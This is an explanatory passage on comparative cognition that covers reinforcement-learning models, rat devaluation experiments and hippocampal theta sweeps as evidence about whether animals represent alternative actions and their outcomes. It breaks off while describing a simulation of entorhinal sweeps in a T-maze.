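# How animals and humans came to represent alternative actions and their expected outcomes

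## What does it mean to represent an action one may not take?

Before they act, some organisms represent several things they could do, what each would lead to, and which result would be better. People do this when they compare two jobs or two routes home. Neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists study versions of this capacity under names such as planning, deliberation, goal-directed action and prospection. Comparative psychologists, who study mental capacities across species, disagree about how much of it a rat, a crow or a bee has. The disagreement persists partly because an animal can behave sensibly without representing any alternatives. Natural selection can build in a good response, and reward can strengthen one, without the animal needing any idea of what the response will lead to.

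### Options, outcome predictions and evaluations

The capacity has three parts. An option is an action the organism represents as one it could take now. An outcome prediction represents what would follow if the organism took an option. An evaluation represents how good or bad an option or outcome is for the organism.

A rat runs down a corridor to a fork. Three banana-flavoured pellets lie at the end of the left arm and two cherry-flavoured pellets at the end of the right, and the rat likes both flavours equally. If it represents both turns as open to it, it has options. If it represents that left leads to banana pellets and right to cherry ones, it has outcome predictions. If it ranks three pellets above two, it has an evaluation. A rat that always turns left might have all of these or none of them.

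An animal can have some of these parts without the others. A rat could carry a score for each turn without knowing what lies at the end of either arm. It could also know exactly where each flavour is but not care because it has just eaten its fill. In *Foundations of the Investigation of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, the philosopher Armin Schulz makes a related distinction between reacting to a representation of how the world is and applying a stored rule for what to do directly to what is perceived. An organism can do either without the other. His distinction is slightly different, since a rule for what to do need not include any measure of how good the result is, but it supports the same caution about inferring all the parts from the presence of one.

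The clearest statement of the whole procedure comes from decision theory. In *Decision theory*, an outline for a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Salamon (2009) asked why anyone would design an agent with concepts of "could" and "should" rather than one that acts some other way. She called the procedure the could/would/should algorithm. It starts with a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, labelled as ones the agent could take. It assigns each action aᵢ a number U(aᵢ), the payoff the agent would get if it took that action. It then finds the highest number and triggers the corresponding action. For the rat, the actions are left and right, U(left) is 3 and U(right) is 2, so the rat turns left.

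This definition doesn't require the list or the numbers to be any good, so a programmer could invent both. The number U(aᵢ) also combines prediction with evaluation. A payoff of 3 for turning left might come from predicting banana pellets and then valuing them, or it might just be a score stored from earlier trips. Both would satisfy the definition, so we have to distinguish prediction from evaluation when we interpret its "would".

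One reader of the post, Silas Barta, objected that the definition is far too broad. A planet "could" be somewhere else if other bodies had different masses, and it "should" move as gravitation dictates, so it would seem to be an agent of this kind. Another commenter answered that one must look at the internal dynamics. A planet carries out no computation that evaluates several possible outputs and picks one. That answer seems right, but it makes agency depend on what happens inside the system, which is much harder to determine. One participant knew of no way to make that judgement precise.

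### What a reflex, a cached value and a world model each store

Suppose first that the rat has only a reflex. Its ancestors did well by heading for the stronger smell of food, and three pellets smell more strongly than two. The rat stores only a link from a stimulus to a movement, and nothing it experiences will change that link.

A rat with cached values stores a number for each action in each situation. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain how such numbers arise by trial and error. A standard form of the rule is:

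Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the rat's current state (the fork), a is the action it takes, and Q(s,a) is its stored score for taking that action there. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old score. The reward the rat has just received is r, the state it reaches is s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest score it has stored for any action a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the score. Both are between 0 and 1. The bracket is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the rat got and what it expected. Rescorla and Wagner used a similar gap in 1972 to model how animals learn that one event predicts another, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning*.

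The run ends at the food, so the term for the next step is zero. If each pellet counts as 1 and α is 0.1, the rat's score for turning left rises from 0 to 0.3 after its first trip that way and to 0.57 after its second. Over many trips, the score for the left arm approaches 3 and the score for the right arm approaches 2. The rat compares the two scores and goes left. Psychologists and computer scientists call this model-free control.

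Model-based control uses a world model, an internal structure that predicts how the environment changes under different actions. The rat works out the value of each turn when it needs it:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. R(s,a,s′) is how much the rat values what it gets on the way there. Σ means that the rat adds up the results for every possible next state s′, each weighted by its probability. If the feeder on the left jammed one time in five, the left turn would be worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, still better than 2. The rat stores where each turn leads and what each kind of food is worth.

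Now the banana pellets begin to cause illness, and the rat learns this in its home cage, away from the fork. Back in the corridor, the rat with the reflex follows the smell to the left. The rat with cached values also goes left. Its scores are still 3 for left and 2 for right, because the rule changes a score only when the rat takes that action. The rat with a world model has a new value for banana pellets, say −5. It computes −5 for left and 2 for right, so it turns right on its first run.

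If the illness strikes only after meals in the maze, the cached scores eventually adjust. Assume, generously, that the rat blames its nausea on the turn it took earlier. One bad trip lowers the left score from 3 to 2.2, which is still above the right score of 2, so the rat goes left again. The next bad trip lowers the left score to 1.48, and on the following run the rat turns right. It cannot speed this up by subtracting the spoiled food from the total. As Drummond and Niv explain, a cached value combines all the reward the animal expects from that point on, and the animal has not stored the breakdown.

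Researchers often equate model-free control with habit, in which a situation triggers an action because of past reward, regardless of what the outcome is worth now. They equate model-based control with goal-directed action, which depends on knowing what the action causes and wanting that result now. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that this mapping needs revision, partly because a habit need not involve any representation of expected reward. A rat might have only a strong bond between "fork" and "turn left", without storing the expected rewards of 3 and 2. This rat would also keep turning left after falling ill in its cage, so the persistent left turn cannot show whether a rat has stored expected rewards or only the bond.

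### Looking ahead, looking back and holding a possibility open

A rat with a world model may still lack many of the abilities a person uses at a fork in a path. Looking ahead means representing what lies at the end of a maze arm before turning. To show that a rat looks ahead, an experimenter has to detect this representation before the rat moves and then show that it affects the choice.

Suppose a rat goes right in a maze, eats two pellets, and then sees through a window that the left arm held five today. The five pellets are a fictive outcome, the result that an unchosen option would have given. An obvious test is whether seeing them changes the rat's next choice. A change would still be ambiguous, because the rat could raise the value it assigns to the left arm, as if it had been there, without representing that it could have gone left.

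A marked possibility is a state of affairs that the animal represents as merely possible, alongside others that exclude it. Suppose an experimenter hides a single pellet in one of the arms. The rat might picture it on the left, run there, find nothing, and then picture it on the right. At each moment it has represented one location as the place where the food is. To mark the possibilities, it would have to represent that the pellet is on the left or on the right, not both, and that it does not know which. Evidence for this has to come from behaviour that makes sense only if the rat represents the possibilities this way, such as preparing for both at once. A rat can compare two turns without marking possibilities, since it can run its model for the left arm, keep the result, and then run it for the right.

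### Dennett's four creatures

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) offered a first way to classify such capacities, a four-floor "Tower of Generate-and-Test" that he admitted was "outrageously oversimplified". On each floor, one process generates candidates and another filters them.

Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and natural selection acts on the whole organism. The rat with the reflex is one of these, and if the banana pellets kill it, its design has failed. Skinnerian creatures, named by Dennett after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions one at a time and repeat those that bring reward. The rat with cached values is roughly Skinnerian, and it will do well as long as no early mistake kills it.

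Popperian creatures test possible actions in an inner environment and reject the bad ones before performing them. Dennett borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase for this, saying that it lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". The rat with a world model is a Popperian creature. Dennett stressed that the inner environment must contain a good deal of information about the outer one but cannot be a working replica, because a replica of a hot stove would itself burn. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also equip their inner environment with things that others designed, especially words, so a Gregorian rat could read a warning notice at the fork.

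In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) kept Dennett's tower for the lower floors but gave it up for the upper ones. He also added a floor that Dennett had left out, for what he called Humean creatures. These learn by classical conditioning which events go together, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food, and they can do so without registering whether their own actions turn out well. The omission matters because this kind of learning could also explain a rat's choice at the fork. A rat that fell ill on banana pellets in its cage may recoil from the smell of banana coming from the left arm and so go right. It moves exactly like the rat with the world model, but it has not predicted what a left turn leads to.

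Godfrey-Smith found no fixed order among the abilities above the Skinnerian floor. Bees can learn an abstract relation such as "larger than" and apply it to new objects. Other animals build maps of their surroundings, and understanding causes may be a separate ability. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns patterns will expect fruit the next time the wind blows, while one that reasons about causes may shake the branch itself. Learning from others can also appear below the top floor. Researchers have reported imitation in red-footed tortoises and stingrays, which have no notable social lives.

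Godfrey-Smith also pointed out that Dennett used two different standards for a Popperian creature. By the looser standard, an animal qualifies if it uses any information from its surroundings to filter which actions it tries, so classical conditioning is enough. The stricter standard requires the animal to consider possible actions, predict what would happen if it took them, evaluate those outcomes, and reject the actions that would turn out badly. People meet the stricter standard. Godfrey-Smith thought it unclear whether any other animal does, though he thought some mammals and birds might. He set aside the work on fictive rewards in rats because he had not yet worked out how it related to the question.

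### Morgan's canon

Dennett used nest-building to show how little behaviour can reveal about the process behind it. A child who has studied a weaverbird could choose the same pieces of grass and weave them in the same order into an identical nest. A film of the two would seem to show the same thing happening twice. Yet Dennett supposed that the bird runs a set of narrow routines that evolution built in, which have very little in common with what goes on in the child. Even a complete record of behaviour can leave such a difference hidden. In noughts and crosses, a table that lists one good move for every position can give the same moves as a program that searches ahead, but only the program represents moves that it does not make.

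Morgan's canon is the traditional guard against reading too much into such cases. The British polymath Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) reproduces Morgan's drawing of his dog lifting a gate latch with its head. The dog first lifted the latch by accident and in time learned to open the gate. A visitor who saw only the learned behavior might well have concluded that the dog understood how the latch worked.

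Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", though most people now read his canon as a preference for the simpler explanation. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, argues that simplicity may in some respects be the opposite of what Morgan intended. For example, the simplest explanation of a dog's clever behavior is that the dog thought the matter through as a person would. Simplicity also depends on whether one counts mental processes or evolutionary changes. Because chimpanzees are so closely related to humans, crediting them with humanlike causal learning may require fewer evolutionary changes than denying it to them, even though it adds a mental process.

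Halina describes a more limited use that withstands these objections. Where researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out that explanation before inferring anything more sophisticated. This gives experimenters a list of alternative explanations to eliminate, but does not show that any of them is correct. An animal that fails a poorly designed test of planning may still be able to plan.

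To rule out alternative mechanisms, an experimenter needs a situation in which the mechanisms produce different behaviour. The experimenter would make the rat sick on the banana pellets away from the fork, remove the food and its smell from both arms, and then watch which way the rat turns on its first run.

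## Do animals act on an expected outcome or from habit?

Researchers have run the test with the sick rat many times, usually with a lever in place of a fork. The test is based on two conditions for goal-directed action. The animal must know what the action causes, and it must want that result at the time. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out these conditions, often called the belief criterion and the desire criterion, in 1990.

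In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended the argument against two critics. Heyes and Dickinson worried that explanations based on beliefs and desires are too easy to apply. Someone could say that a sunflower turns because it wants the sun, so there must be conditions under which such an explanation fails.

The belief is a prediction of the outcome, and the desire is an evaluation of it. Neither criterion requires the animal to have several options. A rat with only one lever can meet both criteria without representing another action it could take.

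### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

The experimenters then gave every rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with illness. The experimental group came to dislike the food it had pressed the lever for, and the control group came to dislike the free food. Comparing the two groups controls for the possibility that a rat might press less simply because recent illness has left it unwell or wary of eating.

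Finally the rats went back to the lever, which now produced nothing. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. Later tests, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The experiment depends on testing the rats without reward, which psychologists call an extinction test. If spoiled pellets kept coming, a rat with only a cached value for pressing would eventually stop pressing, just as the rat at the fork stopped turning left. If no pellets come, each press brings a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a cached value of 1 falls to about 0.48 after seven presses, whichever food the rat has come to dislike. If the rats had only cached values, the groups would therefore not differ in extinction, but Adams and Dickinson found that they did.

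So the rats had stored something about which food the lever produced, and they combined it with the food's current value. It is less clear when they did this. A rat might think of the food while standing at the lever, or it might already have lowered the value it placed on the lever while ill in its cage. Both require knowledge of what pressing the lever leads to, but only in the first case does the rat look ahead at the moment of choice.

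### Making the action pointless

Contingency degradation changes the effect of pressing a lever without changing the value of the food, as devaluation does. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals in goal-directed behavior* describes the typical experiment, in which an animal learns to press a lever for a pellet, and then the same pellets start to arrive whether it presses or not. The animal presses less, which suggests that it updates its knowledge of the link between action and outcome.

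A simple measure of that link is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which the rat presses and in none of the others. ΔP is then 0.05. If free pellets are added so that one also arrives in 5% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Pressing then earns the rat no extra food, even though food follows a press as often as before.

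A rat with cached values might also slow down here, because free pellets would raise the value of sitting still and the lever would lose its advantage. A better design uses two levers that earn different foods and gives only one of the foods away. A higher value for sitting still would reduce pressing on both levers equally. If the rat mainly stops pressing the lever whose food is now free, it must have stored which lever brings which food.

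### Chicks behind the looking-glass

Walking towards food looks like a clear case of acting for a goal. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old at the start, in an alley where walking towards food could move it further away. The chicks had already learned to eat from the food cup. Photocells tracked each chick's silhouette while a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. For the other 20, it moved half as far, so they could reach it by walking towards it. For half the chicks in each group, everything the chick could see moved along with the cup.

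Suppose the food cup is a distance d away and the chick walks x towards it. The cup moves 2x away, so the gap grows to d + 2x − x = d + x. If the chick instead walks x away from the cup, the cup follows by 2x and the gap shrinks to d − x. For the control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so walking towards it still shrank the gap, to d − x/2, though they had to walk further than usual to reach it.

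Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a minute per trial to reach the cup. The control chicks succeeded on 94% of trials when all their surroundings moved and on 99% when only the cup did. The chicks that had to walk away succeeded on 22% and 35%, respectively. These chicks were not sluggish, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the motor off, they reached the cup on 97% and 100% of trials.

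One exception was a chick that learned to sidestep with its head up, apparently watching a piece of glitter tape fixed above the cup, and to lower its head only when the tape was in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it put its head down too early, it chased the cup away like the others. The chicks whose cup moved alone had glitter tape at the spot where they and the cup would meet. Their performance improved as they learned to walk to the tape, then got worse as they began to turn towards the cup too soon.

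Hershberger was testing the view of the control theorist William Powers that an animal intends a perception, here the sight of the cup growing larger, and that its legs move automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. When the feedback is reversed, the same loop makes the difference grow. Hershberger did not conclude that chicks lack intentions. On Powers's account the chick wants something and may have a kind of goal, but it doesn't meet the belief criterion because it doesn't choose its steps by predicting what they will do.

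The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that a success rate of around 30% might be enough to sustain a chick's belief that approaching a bowl gets it food. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and pecked at it. The pigeon was put on an omission schedule, in which each peck cancelled the food. The stimulus then stopped signalling food, and the pecking died out. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had been pecking because it believed that pecks brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the pecking rather than revived it.

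This is a good reply about pecking at food signals, though it rests on the record of an individual bird. It doesn't settle what a chicken or pigeon could do with some other action. Allen and Bekoff also objected that such tests neglect an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson replied that a behaviour will look rational in the surroundings where it evolved, whatever produces it, so an experimenter has to change how the world normally works to find out what does.

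### Could a simpler link pass the test?

The pigeon's mistake suggests a weakness in the devaluation test. A rat might avoid a lever because the lever signals spoiled food, just as it might recoil from the smell of banana. Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, studied rats that had come to handle a lever that appeared before food. An aversion to the food could reduce this behaviour too, depending on where the rats had acquired the aversion. A rat could therefore touch the lever less while knowing only that the lever goes with food.

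If a rat can push a single rod to either side and each direction earns a different food, the sight of the rod predicts both foods equally. That sight therefore can't explain why a rat would give up only the push whose food has lost its value. A rat that does so must have stored something about the pushes.

The next objection is that the rat may have linked a push or a press to a particular food, but with the link running from the food to the action. During training, the room makes the rat expect food just before it presses, so it could come to associate the thought of food with pressing, much as it might associate a light with pressing. The thought of food would later trigger the press. If illness has since made that thought unpleasant, it may be a weaker trigger. The rat would then pass the devaluation test without representing pressing as something that causes food.

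Evidence about links from outcome to response comes from experiments in which a cue that signals a particular food prompts the action that earns it. If such a link explained why a rat stops working for a devalued food, devaluing the food should also weaken the cue's effect. According to *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* (2018), most of these experiments have failed to show that it does. The thought of a food seems able to trigger an action even when the food is unwanted, so the link is poorly suited to explain why the rat stops. However, Seabrooke and colleagues have argued that the standard design is bad at detecting an effect of the food's value.

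*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) replies more directly with an experiment in which rats had two responses and two cues. The cue determined which response earned food. Across training, both cues and both responses went with food equally often, so a link from food to response could not determine which response was right at a given moment. A link from cue to response could, but it would not depend on the food's value. In an extinction test after the food was devalued, the rats made the response that fitted the cue less often but did not reduce the other response. Neither link alone explains this result. The better explanation is that the cue retrieved a particular pairing of response and outcome.

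One can still call that pairing an association, but it contains the information that this response, in this situation, goes with that food, and the rat uses it together with the food's present value. The associative account now includes most of what the belief criterion requires. Devaluation alone can't show whether the rat also represents the response as a cause in some richer sense.

Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, raised a different doubt, which is that an animal could press a lever less after a meal without predicting anything. A model-free learner could do this by counting its hunger as part of its current state and storing separate scores for "at the lever, hungry" and "at the lever, full". I see no way to rule this out when an animal is given only one food and has often encountered the lever both hungry and full.

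It works less well against Adams and Dickinson's experiment. Their rats had never pressed the lever while averse to its food, so they couldn't have learned a score for that condition.

### When an action becomes a habit

The same rat can pass the test early in training and fail it later. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first discovered that devaluation reduces lever pressing after moderate training but not after overtraining, and later experiments replicated this.

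Dickinson argued in 1985 that pressing becomes a habit when a rat stops experiencing the connection between its own behaviour and the food, not because of the amount of training itself. An overtrained rat loses that experience because it presses at a high and steady rate, so it no longer finds out what happens when it presses less.

If Dickinson was right, a schedule that hides the connection between pressing rate and food should produce habits even without long training. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance p of producing food, so a rat that presses b times a minute gets an average of pb pellets a minute, and pressing twice as fast doubles the yield. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after an average wait of T minutes and the next press collects it, so the rat gets roughly 1/(T + 1/b) pellets a minute. With T at one minute, going from 10 presses a minute to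 20 raises the yield only from about 0.91 to 0.95, which gives the rat little opportunity to notice that pressing faster brings more food. Devaluation tends to reduce pressing more after ratio training than after interval training, as Dickinson's account predicts.

The account also fits an experiment in which participants worked for video clips. Participants who could choose between two actions throughout training switched to the other action once they had seen enough of one clip. Those who trained on one action at a time later chose both equally, even though the two groups had performed the actions equally often. Chronic stress can also push rats towards habit. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) point out in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* that habits take less effort than deliberation but are less flexible.

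These findings support the view that two systems share control of behaviour. This could also explain why devaluation seldom abolishes responding altogether. After devaluation, a rat presses less, which habit alone would not explain, but it still presses some of the time for food it no longer wants. Dickinson suspected that pressing was partly goal-directed and partly habitual, and that habit produced the remaining presses.

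Researchers diagnose habit when behavior fails to change after an outcome is devalued, but this failure can have other causes. The food may not have lost all its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that incomplete devaluation can make people's goal-directed actions look like habits. An animal may also not yet know that its new condition changes what the food is worth. Heyes and Dickinson cite rats that adjusted their pressing after a change from hunger to thirst only if they had already consumed the rewards while thirsty. With the right controls, a drop in responding is therefore better evidence for goal-directed control than persistence is for habit.

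This matters most for humans, in whom experimenters have had trouble reproducing the effect of overtraining. Addiction researchers have had similar trouble. Long exposure to drugs seems to impair goal-directed control in animals, but *Intact corticostriatal control of goal-directed action in Alcohol Use Disorder* (2020) reports that people with the disorder adjusted their choices normally after an outcome lost value. Earlier studies had found impairments in alcohol and cocaine dependence, while several found none in tobacco dependence. The animal result may partly reflect the task, since pressing a single lever over and over encourages habits by design.

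This evidence weakens the idea that repetition reliably shifts control of an action from a system that uses the outcome's present value to one that ignores it, at least in people and with the amounts of training that fit into an experiment. It doesn't undermine the distinction between the two.

### Which animals pass?

The evidence that animals act on an expected outcome is strongest for rats. Experimenters have changed the value of the food and, separately, the connection between the action and the food, and have tested the rats without reward. Mice also switch levers after eating their fill of the food from one lever. People pass many versions of the test, but their results are harder to compare with a rat's because a person can be told what a button does.

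The usual test for monkeys is slightly different. A monkey learns which objects cover which of two foods, eats as much as it wants of one food, and then chooses between objects. Monkeys tend to avoid the objects that go with the food they have just eaten. To do this, they must know which food to expect and what it is worth to them now. But the object signals the food, so it is more like the lever that signaled food in Amaya and colleagues' experiment than a rod that moves in two directions. The test therefore doesn't isolate what the monkey knows about the effect of its own action.

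The chicks and the pigeon failed when approaching and pecking became counterproductive, but scrub jays are more impressive. A jay that has hidden two foods and then eaten its fill of one searches mainly where it hid the other. It remembers where each food is and uses its current appetite to choose between the places. This is good evidence that the jay predicts an outcome, but it could be drawn to a remembered place without representing that searching there produces the food.

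Bennett proposes that early vertebrates, including fish, learned by model-free reinforcement and used maps of space without simulating future actions, and that planning came later, with the first mammals. He stresses that this does not mean early vertebrates acted from habit, since learned scores that depend on hunger could make them sensitive to devaluation. A fish that stopped working for food after a large meal would therefore not be evidence against his hypothesis. A better test would train a fish to perform two actions for two different foods, devalue one food outside the apparatus, and then see which action the fish chooses when neither food is delivered.

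Experiments on crickets show why the same precaution is necessary with insects. A thirsty cricket learns that an odour signals water, and it responds less to the odour after drinking its fill. With much longer training, it keeps responding even after it has drunk. This closely resembles a rat's shift from goal-directed action to habit, but the cricket has learned about an odour, not an action. The experiment also has only one reward, so the loss of thirst could weaken the response to any odour linked with water. Bennett describes a similar arrangement in the earliest animals with left and right sides, whose sensory neurons for food cues would have responded directly to hunger signals. Such an animal can evaluate food cues according to its needs without predicting what its own movements will bring.

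## Does a rat at a fork compare the paths ahead?

The devaluation experiments did not show when a rat thinks about the outcome of its action. To find out whether rats do this at the moment of choice, researchers have watched them at forks in mazes and recorded their brain activity before they turn.

### Looking back and forth

A rat at a fork often stops and turns its head towards one arm and then the other before setting off. Robert Yerkes described this behaviour in 1907, and Karl Muenzinger later named it vicarious trial and error. The name implies that the rat is trying out each arm in its head instead of walking down it, a theory that Edward Tolman developed.

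*The hippocampus and exploration* (Johnson, Varberg and colleagues, 2012) describes three phases that Tolman saw in learning. At first a rat picks arms at random and hardly pauses. Then it looks back and forth a great deal while its choices improve. Once it chooses correctly nearly every time, it stops looking back and forth. This fits the idea that rats deliberate while a task is new and later act from habit. Tolman's rival Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought" at the fork, since it didn't explain how thinking leads to movement.

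In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) tested whether the behaviour depends on the hippocampus, a brain region that rats need for many kinds of spatial memory. They trained rats on a maze that forked twice and led to four boxes, one of which held cereal the rat could reach. The cereal stayed in the same box for nine more trials after a rat found it, and then moved. The experimenters destroyed an average of about 60% of the hippocampus in six rats and gave five others a sham operation. They also put a small gap in front of each box for the rats to jump, so that a wrong choice took more effort.

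The rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately, though still better than chance. Over the 16 sessions they looked back and forth about as often as the others. But rats with an intact hippocampus looked more before they had found the food than afterwards, while the damaged rats looked little in either period. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because Bett and colleagues tested each group separately. A difference that is significant in five rats but not in six others doesn't by itself show that the groups differ.

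The same rats then learned to choose between a black curtain and a white one. Hippocampal damage had no detectable effect on their accuracy or on how much they looked back and forth. Rats with and without the damage looked often in the first sessions and seldom by the eighth. When the experimenters added a grey curtain that never led to food, the rats looked more and chose less accurately, even though the correct colour was the same as before. So a rat can look back and forth without much of its hippocampus, and it may do so for several reasons, including simply to see the curtains.

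Johnson and colleagues offer an explanation for why looking would fade once the rat has found the food. They propose that a rat directs its attention to wherever it expects to learn most. The expected gain in information from checking a place is:

Σ p(y) Σ p(h|y) log₂ [p(h|y) / p(h)]

Here h is a hypothesis about where the food is, and p(h) is the probability the rat gives it. y is what the rat finds in a box, either food or nothing, and p(h|y) is the probability it would then give h. Suppose the rat thinks each of the four boxes is equally likely to hold the food. Finding food in a box would raise that box's probability from 1/4 to 1, a gain of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Finding nothing would raise the probability of each of the other three from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of about 0.42 bits. The expected gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits. Once the rat has found the food and knows that the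 food won't move, the expected gain from another check is zero.

On this account, a rat that looks back and forth is searching its memory as well as the maze, because it must predict what it would find in each place. But the formula measures how much the rat would learn, not how much it would like the result. So even if the account is right, the head movements alone can't show that the rat is ranking the arms by their payoffs.

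### Reading a position from place cells

Recording from the hippocampus gives a more direct view. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. If researchers know the fields of enough cells, they can work backwards from the firing to a position. With no prior preference for any position, the usual calculation is:

P(x|s) ∝ Π [Δt fᵢ(x)]^sᵢ × exp[−Δt Σ fᵢ(x)]

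P(x|s) is the probability that the firing represents position x. fᵢ(x) is the average firing rate of cell i at x, and sᵢ is the number of times that cell fired during a short window of length Δt. Π multiplies the terms for all the cells, and Σ adds up their rates.

Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm and twice a second in the right, and cell B does the opposite. In a 20-millisecond window, A fires once and B doesn't fire. The exponential term is the same for both arms, so we only need to compare A's expected spike count, which is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 in the left arm and 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 in the right. The left arm is therefore ten times as probable. With a hundred cells, the same method can often locate the rat to within several centimetres.

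While a rat moves, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Early in each cycle, the active cells tend to be those with fields at or just behind the rat. Later, cells with fields further ahead become active instead. The decoded position therefore starts near the rat and moves forward in each cycle. This forward movement is called a theta sweep.

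The calculation gives a place but doesn't measure how much the rat wants to be there. It always returns the best match among the positions on the researchers' map, even if the firing represents somewhere off the map.

### Sweeps down both arms

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported how place cells fired when rats in a maze with several forks paused at the one where a wrong turn set them back most. As Johnson and colleagues summarise the result, the cells began to fire outside their usual fields, and the position decoded from their firing swept from the fork towards the feeders. These sweeps ran along paths the rat might take and appeared at a place where rats show vicarious trial and error, so they looked very much like the process Tolman's theory described.

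Kay and colleagues reported a more regular pattern in 2020. As rats ran up the stem of a maze towards a left or right turn, sweeps extended down one arm in one theta cycle and down the other arm in the next. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (Comrie, Frank and Kay, 2022) describes this alternation as lasting for many consecutive cycles. A rat could therefore represent each arm about four times a second. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) discusses a brain circuit that might keep the future paths separate in this way. *Thinking about possibilities* takes such findings to suggest that even relatively simple mammalian brains can represent two alternatives.

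The sweeps did not predict which way the rat would turn. This is compatible with deliberation, because an animal comparing two arms should represent both, whichever it takes. We would also expect this result if the sweeps had nothing to do with the choice.

The hippocampus may supply the options while another region selects among them. Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021), in *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of nine rats that had to alternate between two side arms for food. Theta sweeps in the hippocampus covered the alternatives, while similar sequences in the prefrontal cortex predicted the coming choice. But slower patterns of firing in both regions distinguished left from right while the rat was still on the central stem. The rat may therefore have settled on an arm before it got near the fork,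 too early for the sweeps to help it decide.

Other recordings show signs of the choice before the rat acts. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, firing in the start box was enough to identify the route a rat was about to take. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* reports that cells active in a start box also tended to fire on the paths to and from the places where food might be. These findings are good evidence that rats represent where they are going, but a rat could do this after considering only one route.

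### Alternation where there is nothing to choose

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found the same alternation in rats looking for crumbs in an open box. They recorded hundreds of cells at once in the medial entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, and in the neighbouring parasubiculum. The entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern.

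In all 16 rats, sweeps ran out in a straight line about 24° to one side of the head, then to the other side in the next cycle. They averaged 22 centimetres long. About 80% of runs of three successive sweeps alternated sides, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the order. Hippocampal sweeps usually went to the same side as entorhinal ones and came about 19 milliseconds later.

The alternation continued in darkness, in unfamiliar surroundings and during REM sleep. On raised tracks, the sweeps extended off the side into empty space. The rat had never been there and couldn't go there, so it is hard to regard those places as options.

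Vollan and colleagues suggested that alternating sweeps between left and right covers nearby space efficiently. They simulated an agent that sent out a sweep at each step in whichever direction overlapped least with its earlier sweeps. As the agent moved forward, its sweeps soon began to alternate, about 33° to each side. The brain needn't calculate overlap to produce this pattern. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* describes a network in which cells that have just been active fire less readily, so cells representing the other side are more likely to fire next.

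Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, then asked whether this automatic pattern could explain the apparent deliberation in mazes. They simulated a rat running up the stem of a T-shaped maze. Its entorhinal signal swept out in a straight line, 20° to the left of its heading in one cycle and 20° to the right in the next, regardless of where the maze was. Each simulated place cell fired according to the straight-line distance between its field and the tip of the sweep.

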